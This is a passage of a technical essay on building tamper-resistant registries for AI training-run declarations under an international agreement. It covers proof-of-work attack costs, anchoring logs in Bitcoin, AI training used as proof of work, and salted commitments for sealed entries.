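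An attacker who overcame all these obstacles could still fail, because people can refuse to accept the new chain. Thousands of users would have copies of the old one, and they would be sure to notice if three months of payments were suddenly replaced. They could agree to continue from the last block before the attack. Budish says he has often heard this objection, and he accepts that such an agreement would make attacks harder. But he replies that users would then be relying on a particular group of people to decide which history is true, which Bitcoin was meant to make unnecessary.

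A registry's members could agree to reject such a change, but they would recognise it from the copies they had kept. In an ordinary log, members could detect the change by keeping a log head, at almost no cost. Proof of work would add protection only for verifiers who had no copy and didn't trust anyone who did.

### Why the defenders have to keep paying

Budish sets out the economics in three equations. Let *N* be the total computing power of the honest miners, *c* the cost of running one unit of that power for the time it takes to mine a block, and *p* the payment for each block. The attacker has *a* times as much power as the honest miners, the attack lasts for *t* blocks, and success is worth *V*.

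```
(1)   N × c  =  p
(2)   a × N × c × t  >  V
(3)   p  >  V / (a × t)
```

Under the first equation, miners keep joining until their costs equal the whole reward. Under the second, an attack must cost more than it gains, or somebody will carry it out. Since N × c appears in both, Budish substitutes p for it in the second and gets the third. It follows that the payment for every block, for as long as the record is in use, has to be large compared with the value of a single attack.

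His main example is a thief who spends bitcoins for an hour, waits another hour to receive the goods, and then erases the payments. The cheapest such attack costs about as much as honest miners spend on 20 blocks, so to deter it, the payment to miners for each block has to exceed 5 per cent of what the thief could steal. Protecting against a theft of $1 billion would require paying miners $2.6 trillion a year.

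Older entries are cheaper to protect because an attacker has more work to redo. To rewrite a 90-day-old declaration, an attacker with twice the honest miners' computing power has to do 180 days' worth of honest work. An attacker with much more power finishes sooner, and the total falls towards 90 days' worth. The safe rule is therefore that miners must earn more in 90 days than the alteration is worth. If hiding the training run is worth $1 billion to the developer, miners would have to earn about $11 million a day, or about $4 billion a year. To make the declaration equally safe after one week, they would have to earn about $52 billion a year.

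Bitcoin's miners have earned about $36 million a day in recent years, so 90 days of their work comes to $3.2 billion. This is far less than the sums in the table of attack costs because it assumes that the attacker can use machines for as long as it needs them and pay only what miners pay. To attack Bitcoin, it would have to buy the machines.

The defenders' costs also rise in proportion to the value of an alteration, so if an alteration becomes ten times as valuable, they have to pay ten times as much. Strengthening a hash function is much cheaper. Each extra bit of length doubles the work of searching for a second text with the same hash and costs the defenders almost nothing.

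An attacker may get much of its money back. Once its chain becomes the official one, the attacker collects the rewards for the blocks in that chain. Budish shows that these rewards cover the whole cost of the attack if the attacker is as efficient as the honest miners, the mining difficulty doesn't change, and the currency keeps its value. He considers this case unrealistic, and the difficulty would change several times during a 90-day attack. But if a registry's members paid the miners' rewards, they would pay for part of any successful attack on their own record.

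*On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (2024) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and claims that a modified version of Bitcoin can be economically secure while staying open to everyone. Budish discusses one proposed modification, by Leshno, Pass and Shi. To prevent payments from being erased, the system stops when two signed transactions conflict and cannot resume until somebody outside it restarts it. In a registry, this would let any developer halt the record by signing two conflicting declarations.

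### When an attack makes the machines worthless

Budish allows an exception if miners use specialised machines and an attack destroys the value of those machines. The attacker then loses the value of the hardware as well as the running costs. Budish put the value of all Bitcoin's machines at about $12.5 billion. Running costs for the two-hour attack come to $5 million, so losing the hardware's value would make the attack about 2,500 times as expensive. He thinks this may explain why nobody has attacked Bitcoin.

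The gain would be much smaller for an old declaration. Redoing 90 days of work already costs at least $3.2 billion, so losing $12.5 billion of machines would make the attack only about five times as expensive.

It is also unclear what would make the machines worthless. The currency might collapse after an attack, but this would harm everyone who relied on it, and some attackers would want that. A state trying to wreck an agreement on AI training might be glad to see the registry lose all credibility. Users could change the puzzle so that the attacker's machines no longer worked, but honest miners would lose theirs too. The next attacker could then use ordinary computers, at least until someone designed new specialised ones. A court could confiscate the machines if it had power over the attacker, which is doubtful when the attacker is a state. (Proof of stake tries to solve the problem by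 taking the attacker's deposit.)

### Attacks on smaller chains

Nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin by July 2024, when Budish compiled a list of known cases. Smaller chains that had split off from Bitcoin or Ethereum were less fortunate. The best-documented attacks are those on Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic:

| Chain | Date | Blocks replaced | Approximate time covered | Reported theft |
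|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | 22 | 3.7 hours | $18.6 million |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | 140 | 30 minutes | $1.1 million |
| Bitcoin Gold | January 2020 | 16 | 2.7 hours | $72,000 |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | 3,700 | 13 hours | $5.6 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | 4,200 | 15 hours | $1.7 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | 7,000 | 25 hours | Unknown |

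(Wang and colleagues describe the January 2019 case as three attacks that replaced thousands of blocks, which sounds more like August 2020.)

The list shows how much the attackers took but leaves out what they spent. It does show that a large market value is weak protection. Bitcoin Gold was worth about $1 billion when attackers took $18.6 million, and Ethereum Classic was worth between $760 million and $860 million during the three attacks of August 2020. The second and third of those attacks also show that a chain doesn't necessarily become safer once its weakness is publicly known.

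All six attacks rewrote about a day of records or less. A 90-day-old declaration would have survived each of them, but one filed that morning might not have. Thieves only need to go back far enough to erase their own payments, so we can't infer much from these cases about how far a determined attacker could have gone.

Outsiders noticed at least some of the attacks quickly. A monitoring system at MIT detected the January 2020 attacks on Bitcoin Gold within hours, according to Wang and colleagues. When someone repeatedly attacked another chain, Bitcoin SV, in 2021, exchanges suspended or restricted trading in it. A registry has no exchanges that could cut off an attacker's profit. The developer gains as soon as verifiers believe the false figure.

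### A chain built only for a registry

Suppose the members of an agreement start their own proof-of-work chain and pay its miners $10 million a year. This would be generous for a database with a few hundred entries, but it is less than Bitcoin's miners earn in a day. How easily someone could rewrite the chain would depend on the puzzle its miners solve.

If the registry uses Bitcoin's puzzle, its budget buys about 0.08 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power. MARA, a listed mining company, had 52.5 exahashes per second at the end of 2025, according to Wang and colleagues. That is about 90 times the registry's power, so MARA alone could rewrite a 90-day-old entry in about a day. At the miners' own costs, it would spend around $2.5 million. The developer would need to persuade only one such company to interrupt its normal business for a day.

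A puzzle suited to general-purpose chips would be worse, because the companies the registry is meant to track own huge numbers of them. At $2 an hour per chip, $10 million a year pays for about 570 AI chips running continuously. The developer in the invented case has 100,000 chips, about 175 times as many. If its chips solved the puzzle at the same rate, the developer could replace 90 days of the record in just over 12 hours.

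The members could design a new puzzle and order special chips for it. Nobody else would own any at first, so an attacker would have to get them made. But by Budish's reasoning, a chain with this budget would support only about $10 million worth of machines. A state could order slightly more machines than the members had for less than many government computer systems cost.

To make an alteration worth $1 billion unprofitable after 90 days, the members would have to raise their payments to about $4 billion a year, 400 times the original budget. They would have to keep paying that much, because if payments fell, miners would leave and new declarations would immediately be easier to rewrite.

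Whoever controls most of the computing power can also suppress declarations without rewriting anything, by refusing to build on any block that contains them. The richest state can buy that majority under proof of work, whereas it would have only one vote in a ledger with ten validators.

A treaty has a list of members, so it doesn't need computation to stop people voting under invented names. Its members can also copy the latest block's hash into each declaration before they sign it, as they could with a log head. The developer could then redo all the work and still fail, because any declaration a rival state had filed after the altered record would contain a hash from the old chain, and only the rival could sign a replacement.

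## Can a registry rely on an existing blockchain, or on AI training as its proof of work?

A registry's members could avoid paying their own miners by keeping an ordinary log and anchoring it in Bitcoin, whose miners are already paid. Or they could run their own chain but replace the proof-of-work puzzle with computation that somebody needs anyway, such as training an AI model.

### Putting a log head into Bitcoin

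OpenTimestamps is free software for anchoring any file in Bitcoin. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, released it for public testing in 2016, and according to conference slides from SFSCON (2025), dozens of companies use it. For a log with eight declarations, it would work like this:

1. The operator signs the log head for the eight entries, hashes it, and sends the 32-byte hash to an OpenTimestamps server.
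2. The server joins it with every other hash that arrived in the same second, using the same kind of tree as the log, and stores the root.
3. From time to time, the server combines its stored roots into one hash and puts that in a Bitcoin transaction.
4. A miner adds the transaction to a block. The block's transactions also form a tree, whose root goes into an 80-byte header at the top of the block.
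5. A few hours after step 1, the operator downloads the hashes that connect its log head to that header and keeps them as proof.

A verifier who holds the developer's declaration, D2, uses the inclusion proof to compute the log's root, hashes the log head, and repeats the hashing steps in the timestamp proof. If the result matches the header of a block in the Bitcoin chain, D2 existed before that block. The verifier doesn't have to trust the server, which can go offline or lose data but can't produce a false proof. By default, the software uses two servers in case one disappears.

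Anchoring a registry in Bitcoin, by putting a hash of it in a transaction, costs little. *Catena*, Tomescu and Devadas's 2017 design for keeping a log inside Bitcoin, reports that a transaction carrying one hash takes about 235 bytes and cost 12 US cents in November 2016. Fees now come to about 0.023 bitcoins per block, judging by pool figures from Hashrate Index, a mining data service. If a block holds a million bytes and a bitcoin costs $100,000, the same transaction costs about 54 cents, so anchoring the registry once a day would cost around $200 a year.

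OpenTimestamps is free to use because one transaction can serve all its users. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd used it to timestamp the Archive's 750 million files. He used a single transaction, which at 54 cents would cost less than a billionth of a dollar per file.

### How precise the date is

Miners write the time in each block header. Todd thinks that time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day.

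Dishonest miners could put an early time on a block to help someone backdate a document. *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (Todd, 2016) proposes a safeguard. The verifier takes the latest time on the anchor's block or any of several blocks after it, then adds two hours to allow for faulty clocks. The date is then wrong only if dishonest miners made all of those blocks. If they have a fifth of the computing power, checking six blocks gives a reliable date 99.99 per cent of the time. If they have half, checking ten blocks gives 99.9 per cent.

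Tom Harding objected that dishonest miners could build a separate chain at their own pace, and that with half the mining power they would eventually succeed. Todd agreed that his figures didn't cover this, but replied that such a chain would fool only a verifier cut off from the real Bitcoin network. A registry's members should therefore get block headers from several sources. An error of a few hours rarely matters for a two-week filing deadline.

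### An anchor does not rule out a second history

If the developer in the invented case alters its declaration on the ninetieth day, the new root can't have an anchor older than that day. Even a newcomer with no earlier log head can therefore reject the altered entry, as long as the registry requires every declaration to be anchored within about a day of filing. Without that rule, the operator could present a new anchor and omit the old one.

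With the rule, anchoring protects newcomers even if seven of ten witnesses are dishonest. The witnesses could sign an altered history, but to backdate it they would have to rewrite 90 days of Bitcoin's blockchain, which would cost an outsider tens of billions of dollars.

Timestamping does not protect against a developer that plans ahead. Todd gives the example of someone trying to prove what a colleague said in an online chat last year. If that person had known at the time that the conversation would matter, they could have timestamped two conflicting versions.

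The developer could likewise sign a declaration for each total on the day it files, and the operator could anchor tree A and tree B in the same block. Each state would get a valid proof for the tree it saw. Neither could find the other tree by searching Bitcoin, because that tree's head would be under a hash that covers thousands of unrelated files.

If the registry accepted any timestamped declaration without a log, the developer wouldn't need the operator. It could use OpenTimestamps to anchor hundreds of declarations for free, each with a different total, and later reveal whichever one suited it.

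### One agreed sequence of anchors

Tomescu and Devadas prevent this by using Bitcoin's rule against spending the same money twice. In a log's first transaction, the operator pays itself a small sum. To anchor a head, the operator spends that sum in a new transaction, which carries the head's hash and returns the remainder to the operator. The next anchor has to spend that remainder.

```
first transaction --> head, day 1 --> head, day 2 --> head, day 3
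                                 \
                                  --> rival head, day 2 (rejected)
```

To anchor a rival head for day 2, the operator would have to spend the same coins that anchored the genuine one, and miners would reject that second payment. The operator could anchor both histories only by rewriting part of the Bitcoin blockchain.

A verifier checks that each anchor is in a block, that it spends the bitcoin from the previous anchor, and that it has the right signature. This takes about 600 bytes per anchor, plus the headers of all Bitcoin blocks. There are about 970,000 blocks, so the headers take up about 78 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

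The verifier must also know which transaction starts the sequence, because an operator could start two sequences and show them to different states. The members could print the first transaction's identifier in the treaty. They should also check that each anchored head extends the previous one, since Bitcoin's miners don't check this.

Tomescu and Devadas recommend waiting for at least six blocks before relying on an anchor. This may be too few, and a registry can easily wait a day. Bitcoin split by accident in August 2010, March 2013 and July 2015, and each time it lost enough blocks to undo payments that had seemed final. During the 2013 split, someone spent the same money twice at an exchange, though he soon returned it.

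Someone who steals the operator's key can add false heads or end the sequence, but can't show different heads to different people. Bitcoin also allows transactions that need several signatures, so the members could require seven of ten states to sign each anchor. Todd acknowledges that only a dedicated chain of transactions can guarantee the order of anchors, but warns that it adds cost and complexity and makes the service harder to keep available.

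All this ensures that everyone sees the same statement, but the statement "might be false," as Tomescu and Devadas said in a 2018 lecture.

### Would states accept Bitcoin as a witness?

States might object to relying on a currency they don't control. Fees make up less than 1 per cent of miners' income, according to Hashrate Index. Almost all the rest is newly created bitcoins, so the protection depends on the bitcoin price. ForkLog reported in 2026 that American mining power had fallen slightly because some operators had shut down unprofitable machines or moved into AI, so some miners may end up with AI developers as customers. ForkLog also mentions raids on miners in Xinjiang, and China might not want a treaty to depend on an industry its police are trying to shut down.

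Mining is also concentrated in a few countries. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives the United States 36.7 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power, Russia 17.2 per cent and China 12.2 per cent. No country has a majority, but the United States and Russia together have about 54 per cent. Such figures are estimates. Cambridge University's mining map, for example, used data from pools with only 32 to 38 per cent of total computing power, according to CCAF, the research centre that publishes it.

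Miners usually join pools, which share out the rewards and decide what goes into each block. Foundry, an American pool, has 26.6 per cent of the computing power, AntPool, which belongs to the mining-machine manufacturer Bitmain, has 21 per cent, and F2Pool has 16.4 per cent. The true concentration may be higher. *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (b10c, 2024) found signs that several other pools take their draft blocks from AntPool. According to b10c's *Mining Pool Behavior during Forks*, a 2025 study that allowed for this found that six pools mined more than 95 per cent of blocks.

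These pools could block a new anchor more easily than they could rewrite an old one. If the three largest ignored the registry's transactions, the others would still include them, after about 28 minutes on average. But the three have 64 per cent of the power between them, so they could also refuse to build on any block that contained an anchor. Miners who disagreed could leave, since the pools don't own most of the machines. An OpenTimestamps anchor is harder to single out, because it looks like anyone else's hash. Tomescu and Devadas's sequence is easy to follow, which prevents rival histories but also lets a hostile pool identify the transactions to refuse.

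The chain's rules may change too. Bitcoin's developers reduced the standard limit on data in a transaction to 40 bytes in 2014 and at another point set it to 80, according to links collected by the essayist Gwern. A 32-byte hash fits within either limit. A change in how the chain reaches agreement would matter more. Tomescu and Devadas avoided Ethereum partly because it planned to move to proof of stake. If Bitcoin made the same move or went out of use, members who had saved the headers could still check old anchors and anchor the old heads again elsewhere.

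### Several chains, or a newspaper

A registry can depend less on any one network by using several. The OpenTimestamps format allows one file to have proofs from different sources, and Todd suggests combining Bitcoin with Litecoin, conventional timestamping companies or certificate logs. The members should require a proof from every source on their list, because if one were enough, a forger would choose the weakest. The members would also need a procedure for dropping a source that fails.

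One of the sources could be printed, like the hashes that Surety puts in the New York Times every week, according to its *Our Technology*. A customer can check a document against the printed value without the company's help, according to Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof*. May (1994) noted on a mailing list that Haber and Stornetta called such a notice a "widely witnessed event".

A weekly newspaper gives a less precise date than Bitcoin, and a declaration filed just after publication waits nearly a week for the next issue. But a treaty could name one newspaper in each rival country and one day for the notice. Two conflicting heads would then have to appear in print, where everyone could see them, and a later forgery would require altering library copies on both sides.

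### Using model training as the puzzle

Model training has problems as a replacement for Bitcoin's puzzle, although it takes a lot of computation and produces something people want. Anyone can copy a finished model and claim to have done the work, and many designs waste most of the computation by giving every miner the same task. Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, point out that having miners compete on the same task also weakens the chain. With five equal miners, an attacker has to outpace only one of them, rather than all five combined as in Bitcoin.

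In SEDULity, miners train different models, and each short stage of training gives them a small chance to add a block:

1. A miner locks up a deposit and receives a randomly chosen training task.
2. Before each stage, it drafts a block containing the new declarations, the hash of the previous block, its own identity and a hash of the model's current weights.
3. The hash of the draft determines the order in which the model will see the training data.
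4. The miner trains the stage and hashes the new weights together with the previous block's hash. If the result is below a set threshold, the draft becomes the next block. The main test set the chance at one in 10,000.
5. All the other miners stop work, download the data and the old weights, and repeat that stage to check the result.

Changing a declaration in an old block changes the order of the training data, and therefore the resulting weights. The new weights have a one in 10,000 chance of being below the threshold, so a forger needs about 10,000 stages of training on average to replace the block. The forger must then do the same for every later block. A miner can't copy another miner's weights either, because the order of the data depends on the miner's identity.

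Checking a block takes much longer than in Bitcoin, and an attacker working on a secret chain can skip it. Let *t* be the average time between blocks and *v* the time that honest miners spend checking each one. Cao and colleagues show that the chain is safe only if the attacker's share of the computing power is below this limit:

```
(t - v) / (2t - v)
```

In the main test, blocks arrived every 17.3 stages and most miners needed four stages to check one. This makes the limit 13.3/30.6, or about 43 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if checking took no time.

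Miners also have to finish their tasks honestly to be paid, so a small committee re-runs randomly chosen stages. To catch lazy checkers, each miner secretly varies the training method in a few stages, and the committee has to report which variation the miner used. Cao and colleagues prove that if honest training is profitable and each check has at least an even chance of catching a cheat, modest fines make cheating unprofitable. With five checked stages, a fine of about 3 per cent of the task's reward is enough.

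There is still little evidence that SEDULity works. Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 equal miners, with coin tosses in place of training. At the best setting, 86.8 per cent of the computation went into new training. They compare their setup to training a 10-megabyte model to recognise handwritten digits, with each miner downloading 5 megabytes a second. At that speed, downloading the weights of a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes, would take more than four days. Even at 200 times that speed, every miner would spend half an hour downloading them before it could start checking a block.

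Every miner would also need the hardware to repeat a stage, and would receive the developer's weights and data. The results have to match exactly. Cao and colleagues think miners can ensure this by using the same software or ignoring the least significant digits, but nobody has shown that this would work for a run on 100,000 chips. An earlier way of checking training, by Jia and colleagues, failed when other researchers produced valid proofs with much less work than the real training required.

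### Using matrix multiplication

A smaller unit of work might avoid some of these problems. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication of matrices (large tables of numbers). Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein proposed a puzzle based on this operation in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025).

Cao and colleagues describe how SEDULity could use such a puzzle. The customer hides the contents of both matrices by adding simple random tables to them, and can later remove the effect from the answer with little computation. The miner splits the disguised matrices into small squares, multiplies the squares, and adds up the results in an order set by its draft block. The order changes the running totals but not the final answer, and the miner hashes the running totals to see whether it has won a block.

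This keeps the customer's data private and makes it easy to check part of each task. The drawback is that small tasks may take longer to download than to compute, because doubling the width and height of the matrices multiplies the work by eight but the data by only four. A developer multiplying its own matrices wouldn't have to download them, but the verifiers still would.

### The declarers would own the mining power

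If AI training were the registry's proof of work, the companies and states with the most AI chips would have the most power to rewrite the registry, which contains their own declarations.

The developer in the invented case has 100,000 chips. Under SEDULity's 43 per cent limit, the other participants would need to keep at least 130,000 equally fast chips working on the chain at all times. Several rival developers of similar size might manage this. But companies in one country could exceed the limit together even if none did alone, and any developer's share would grow whenever its rivals paused their training.

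Nobody could be sure that an attacker's share of the computation stayed within the limit, because that share depends on how many chips the attacker has, which is one of the facts the registry is supposed to establish. A state with a large undeclared stock of chips would have a reason to falsify the record and more power to do it than anyone expected. An agreement that successfully limited training could increase the attacker's share, because the members that obeyed it would contribute less computation.

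Making the work useful doesn't make the protection free either. By Budish's reasoning, miners join until the payments they receive equal the costs they can't recover. If training recovers most of the cost of running a chip, a small payment will attract a lot of computing power. But an attacker can recover its costs the same way, provided the models it trains on its secret chain are just as useful. A developer with enough chips could rewrite its old declaration while training its next model.

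Bitcoin's puzzle suits this registry better than AI training does because the puzzle has no other use. AI chips are very inefficient at solving it, so a developer with 100,000 of them has almost no more power over a declaration anchored in Bitcoin than a developer with none.

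## Can declarations stay secret without becoming easier to falsify?

The records described so far work best when every member can read every entry, but developers and states have good reasons not to allow that. A competitor could use a compute figure and a start date to work out how much a developer is spending and roughly when its next model will be ready. A hostile state could use a list of sites to choose targets to attack.

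*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes the same deadlock over North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete declaration at the outset, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would serve as a target list if the talks collapsed. Glaser and Philippe noted in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017) that most states were reluctant to make even baseline declarations of their warheads.

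Philippe and colleagues propose that North Korea publish a single hash, called a commitment, covering all its sites, then reveal the sites one at a time as the talks progress. In a registry of training runs, the log would hold a commitment in place of each declaration. The developer would keep the declaration and later "open" the commitment by showing the declaration to verifiers, who could check that the two matched.

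### Hiding and binding

A commitment is binding if the declarer can't open it as a different statement from the one sealed. It is hiding if nobody else can work out the statement before the declarer opens it. A plain hash is binding, because finding two texts with the same hash takes about 2^128 attempts, but it doesn't hide a statement that people can guess.

Suppose the developer in the invented case rounds its compute figure to three significant digits and publishes the hash, and a rival knows that the figure is between 10^25 and 10^28. There are 900 such figures for each power of ten, from 1.00 to 9.99, so the rival has about 2,700 to try. The rival can hash them all on a laptop in about a millisecond and see which one matches the published hash. If the hash also covers a start date and an end date in a known year, there are about 180 million combinations, which a laptop could hash in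 less than a minute.

The developer can prevent such guessing by adding a salt, a random number that it keeps secret until it opens the commitment. With a 128-bit salt, the rival would have to try 2^128 salts for each possible figure, about as many attempts as finding a collision takes. The salt doesn't make it easier for the developer to falsify its declaration, because opening the commitment as 9×10^25 would still require a collision.

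The salt has to be long enough to prevent guessing, and the published hash long enough to prevent substitution. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) gives an example in which a state commits to a list of empty missile silos. Each line contains a silo's name and a ten-digit random number as the salt. With 300 silos, there are 3 trillion combinations, and a graphics card testing 10 billion a second could try them all in five minutes. The example also shortens each hash to eight characters. This makes guessing less conclusive, because several combinations give the same eight characters, but it also means the commitment no longer binds the state. The state could find a second silo and number that fit a published hash in about 4 billion attempts, which would take the same card less than a second. The example is probably simplified for print, and a real registry should use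 full-length hashes and 128-bit salts.

A developer can show inspectors its compute figure without naming the site if it commits to each item separately and combines the commitments in a hash tree. Each item needs its own salt, because anyone who learned a shared salt from one opened item could use it to guess the contents of the others. *Verifiable Safeguards Records (VSR) for Nuclear Material Accountancy* (Reilly, 2026), a draft format for nuclear records, calls separate salts the most consequential requirement in the design.

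Separate salts don't protect a sealed item that can be worked out from the opened ones. If the developer opens its total compute, number of chips, and the chips' peak speed and utilisation, anyone can calculate that the run took 87 days.

### How a declarer can misuse a sealed entry

Once the commitment is in a well-witnessed log, the developer can't change 3×10^26 to 9×10^25 on the ninetieth day. But it can still cheat in other ways because nobody can see what the entry contains.

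The developer could prepare by filing two commitments, one for each figure. Readers of an open log would notice two totals for the same run, but sealed commitments look like declarations of two different runs. The developer later opens the one for 9×10^25 and leaves the other sealed.

A developer that filed only the true figure could refuse to open the commitment, or say that a fire destroyed the salt. Reilly points out that a commitment without its salt still shows that a declaration existed at a certain time, but nobody can check what it said. The developer might even have filed random bytes, planning to claim the loss later, and verifiers couldn't tell this from a real accident.

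Secrecy also prevents some automatic checks. The validators of a shared ledger can reject a second sale of the same 10,000 chips when they can read both entries, but not when the entries are sealed. (Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden value obeys a rule without revealing it, might restore some of these checks.)

### Numbered slots and fixed opening dates

Reilly's nuclear format assigns a number to each of a facility's records and links each record to the previous one. The registry rejects any record that doesn't come next in the sequence. A registry of training runs could similarly give each run one numbered slot and accept only one original declaration for it.

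This doesn't stop the developer from claiming two slots for one run, so the developer must eventually open every slot. Verifiers would then see two declarations with overlapping dates for the same chips, and could ask which was false. A rule that required the developer to open only "relevant" slots would let the developer choose which ones to open.

The members should agree in advance on when declarations will be opened. A date years away protects commercial secrets better, but by then a forbidden model may have existed for years. They could let inspectors see the compute figure within weeks and keep the site entry sealed for longer. The developer would also have to file its commitment by a deadline, because after the run it could write one to fit whatever had happened since.

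Random selection can add checks between those dates. In Patton and Podvig's scheme, a state promises to keep at least 200 of its 300 silos empty, and opens part of its sealed list every six months:

1. The state publishes the names and locations of all 300 silos, along with 200 hashes that commit it to the list of empty ones.
2. The day before a demonstration, a public source of random numbers, such as one run by the University of Chile, selects two lines from the list.
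3. The state opens both lines, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
4. The random number selects one of the two silos, and the state shows satellites that it is empty.

Since the state doesn't choose the lines, it can't offer a convenient one, and everyone knows which lines it should have opened.

Patton and Podvig select two lines at each demonstration in case the state has listed the same silo twice, but this is a weak safeguard. Suppose the state secretly has 150 loaded silos, leaving only 150 empty ones to fill 200 lines. If it listed 50 loaded silos as empty, each demonstration would have a one in four chance of exposing it. If it listed 50 of the empty silos twice, the chance of selecting two lines that named the same silo would be only one in 400 per demonstration, or about 5 per cent over ten years. Observers who kept every opened line would have about an 80 per cent chance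 of finding a duplicate in that time, but only if the state never replaced the list, which the scheme allows it to do at any time.

A developer could use the same trick in a sealed inventory of chips, listing idle chips twice to hide the ones in use. Philippe and colleagues prevent duplicates by giving every location a fixed position in the hash tree. For North Korea, a grid with points about a mile apart has 151,200 locations, of which perhaps 100 to 200 would contain a site. North Korea commits to "nothing here" for all the others. If the United States suspected a location, it could ask North Korea to open only that entry and show whether it had declared a site there.

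### Treating refusal as a breach

The penalty for refusing to open an entry should be at least as severe as the penalty for the worst violation the entry could reveal. Otherwise, a developer that had exceeded the limit would do better to refuse. Claims of lost data should carry the same penalty, because verifiers can't tell an unlucky developer from a dishonest one.

This is harsh on an honest developer, but a salt is only 16 bytes and easy to copy. The developer could also divide its opening data into ten shares, one for each member state, so that any seven could reconstruct it. But those seven states could then read the declaration early. A dishonest developer could also hand out useless shares, so the rule on refusal would still be necessary.

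*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring data centres, describes a similar problem. In its design, the verifier receives signed hashes of network traffic, while the data centre's owner keeps the traffic because it contains business secrets and customer data. The verifier can later demand that a random sample of the traffic be examined in a secure environment. If a hash doesn't match, the cause might be cheating, faulty software or a flipped bit. Accepting every excuse would weaken deterrence, but treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The draft therefore calls for an agreed series of investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

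If a developer says it has lost a salt, the registry's members could allow it a few weeks to prove its figure in another way, such as by giving inspectors the original training logs. If it can't, they should treat the entry as a breach.

### What the timing of entries reveals

A sealed entry still has a date. If a developer files only when it starts a run, rivals learn when each run began and how many there have been. They might also infer from a sudden series of corrections that something has gone wrong.

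Reilly's remedy is for declarers to file at regular intervals, using padding records when they have nothing to declare. A developer with three large runs a year could file one commitment every Monday, and 49 of the year's 52 would be padding. Each run's number would be sealed inside its entry, so outsiders couldn't count the runs. The extra entries would take up only a few kilobytes.

Padding has to look the same as a real declaration. Reilly requires this, but the format marks padding with its own type number in an unencrypted part of the record. A registry should encrypt the type along with everything else.

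Regular filing also makes a missing commitment easy to notice. If a developer doesn't file on Monday, the other members know that day, whereas a developer that files only when it has a run to declare can file nothing for months without anyone suspecting an omission.

But with 52 sealed entries a year, the developer could also hide alternative versions of a declaration. It could put the true figure in one week's entry and a false figure in the next, then open the false one and claim the other was padding. The members can prevent this by requiring the developer to open the padding too, because an entry that contains 3×10^26 can't be opened as an empty one. Opening the padding would also reveal the dates of the real entries, but by then they would matter less to a competitor.

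### A draft format for AI registers

*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a proposed format for organisations that use AI systems. It is an Internet-Draft (draft-reilly-aigov), a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Reilly, a consultant, submitted it as an individual, and it has no standing as a standard. The first version is dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027. Seven of the documents it cites are Reilly's own drafts.

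The format covers deployed systems rather than training runs. Each record publishes some fields, such as the system's purpose and the model it uses, and seals others, such as the categories of data and the evaluations. It has no field for training compute, though it allows new fields. The commitment for each sealed field is:

```
c = H( name || 0 || salt || 0 || value )
```

The name is the field's label, each 0 is a zero byte, and || means joining the parts end to end. Including the label prevents someone from presenting one field's commitment as another's.

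A registry would need to fix a flaw in this formula before using it. The second zero byte is supposed to mark the end of the salt, but a random salt can also contain zero bytes, and the draft sets only a minimum salt length. In CBOR, the compact format that the draft uses for records, the number 131,077 takes five bytes, and the last two are a zero byte and the byte for 5. If the values are encoded this way, a developer that committed to 131,077 chips could claim a salt four bytes longer and open the same commitment as 5 chips, without having to find a hash collision. Requiring every salt to be exactly 16 bytes would solve the problem.

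To show a field to one verifier, the organisation sends the field's value, its salt and the hashes that connect it to the record. The verifier checks these and confirms that the record is in the register. The organisation also signs the package with the verifier's name inside, so that a leaked copy can be traced. The verifier could easily avoid this by passing on the value, salt and hashes without the signature. Anyone could still check them against the register, and nobody could prove who had leaked them.

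The draft also requires a completeness attestation, which Reilly recommends publishing at least every quarter. The organisation states which parts of its business the register covers, how it looked for AI systems there, how many it found and what gaps it knows about. A developer could similarly state that it had declared every training run above 10^26 FLOP and explain how it had checked. Reilly acknowledges that an attestation can't detect an omission. But a developer that left out a run would have signed a false statement, which a court or treaty body may find easier to punish than silence.

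### Correcting and deleting entries

In Reilly's formats, as in any append-only record, a correction is a new entry and the old one stays. If the figure is sealed, other members can see that the developer has corrected it, but not by how much. A developer could file a series of "corrections" and wait to see which one suited it. The rule about opening every entry must also cover superseded versions. An honest developer could support a lower figure with its training logs.

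Deletion is harder to reconcile with an append-only record. Privacy World's *From Blocks to Rights* (2025) points to a conflict with the GDPR, the European data-protection law, whose Articles 16 and 17 give people rights to have their personal data corrected and erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the board rejects the argument that technical difficulty excuses non-compliance.

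PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that the EDPB's guidelines generally consider unsalted hashes insufficient for confidentiality on a public blockchain. Even a salted hash of personal data still counts as personal data, so the law still applies to it. In its report on the public consultation, EDPB (2026) explained that it also prefers ledgers with approved participants because they make it easier to allocate legal responsibilities. A treaty registry with a fixed list of members would fit that preference.

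The conflict with the GDPR should be small for a registry of training runs, because a company's compute total isn't normally personal data. The names of engineers and contact people are personal data, so the registry could record job titles instead and keep the names in an ordinary database, where someone can delete them. Reilly's AI draft similarly bans direct identifiers of the people whose data a system processes, even in sealed form.

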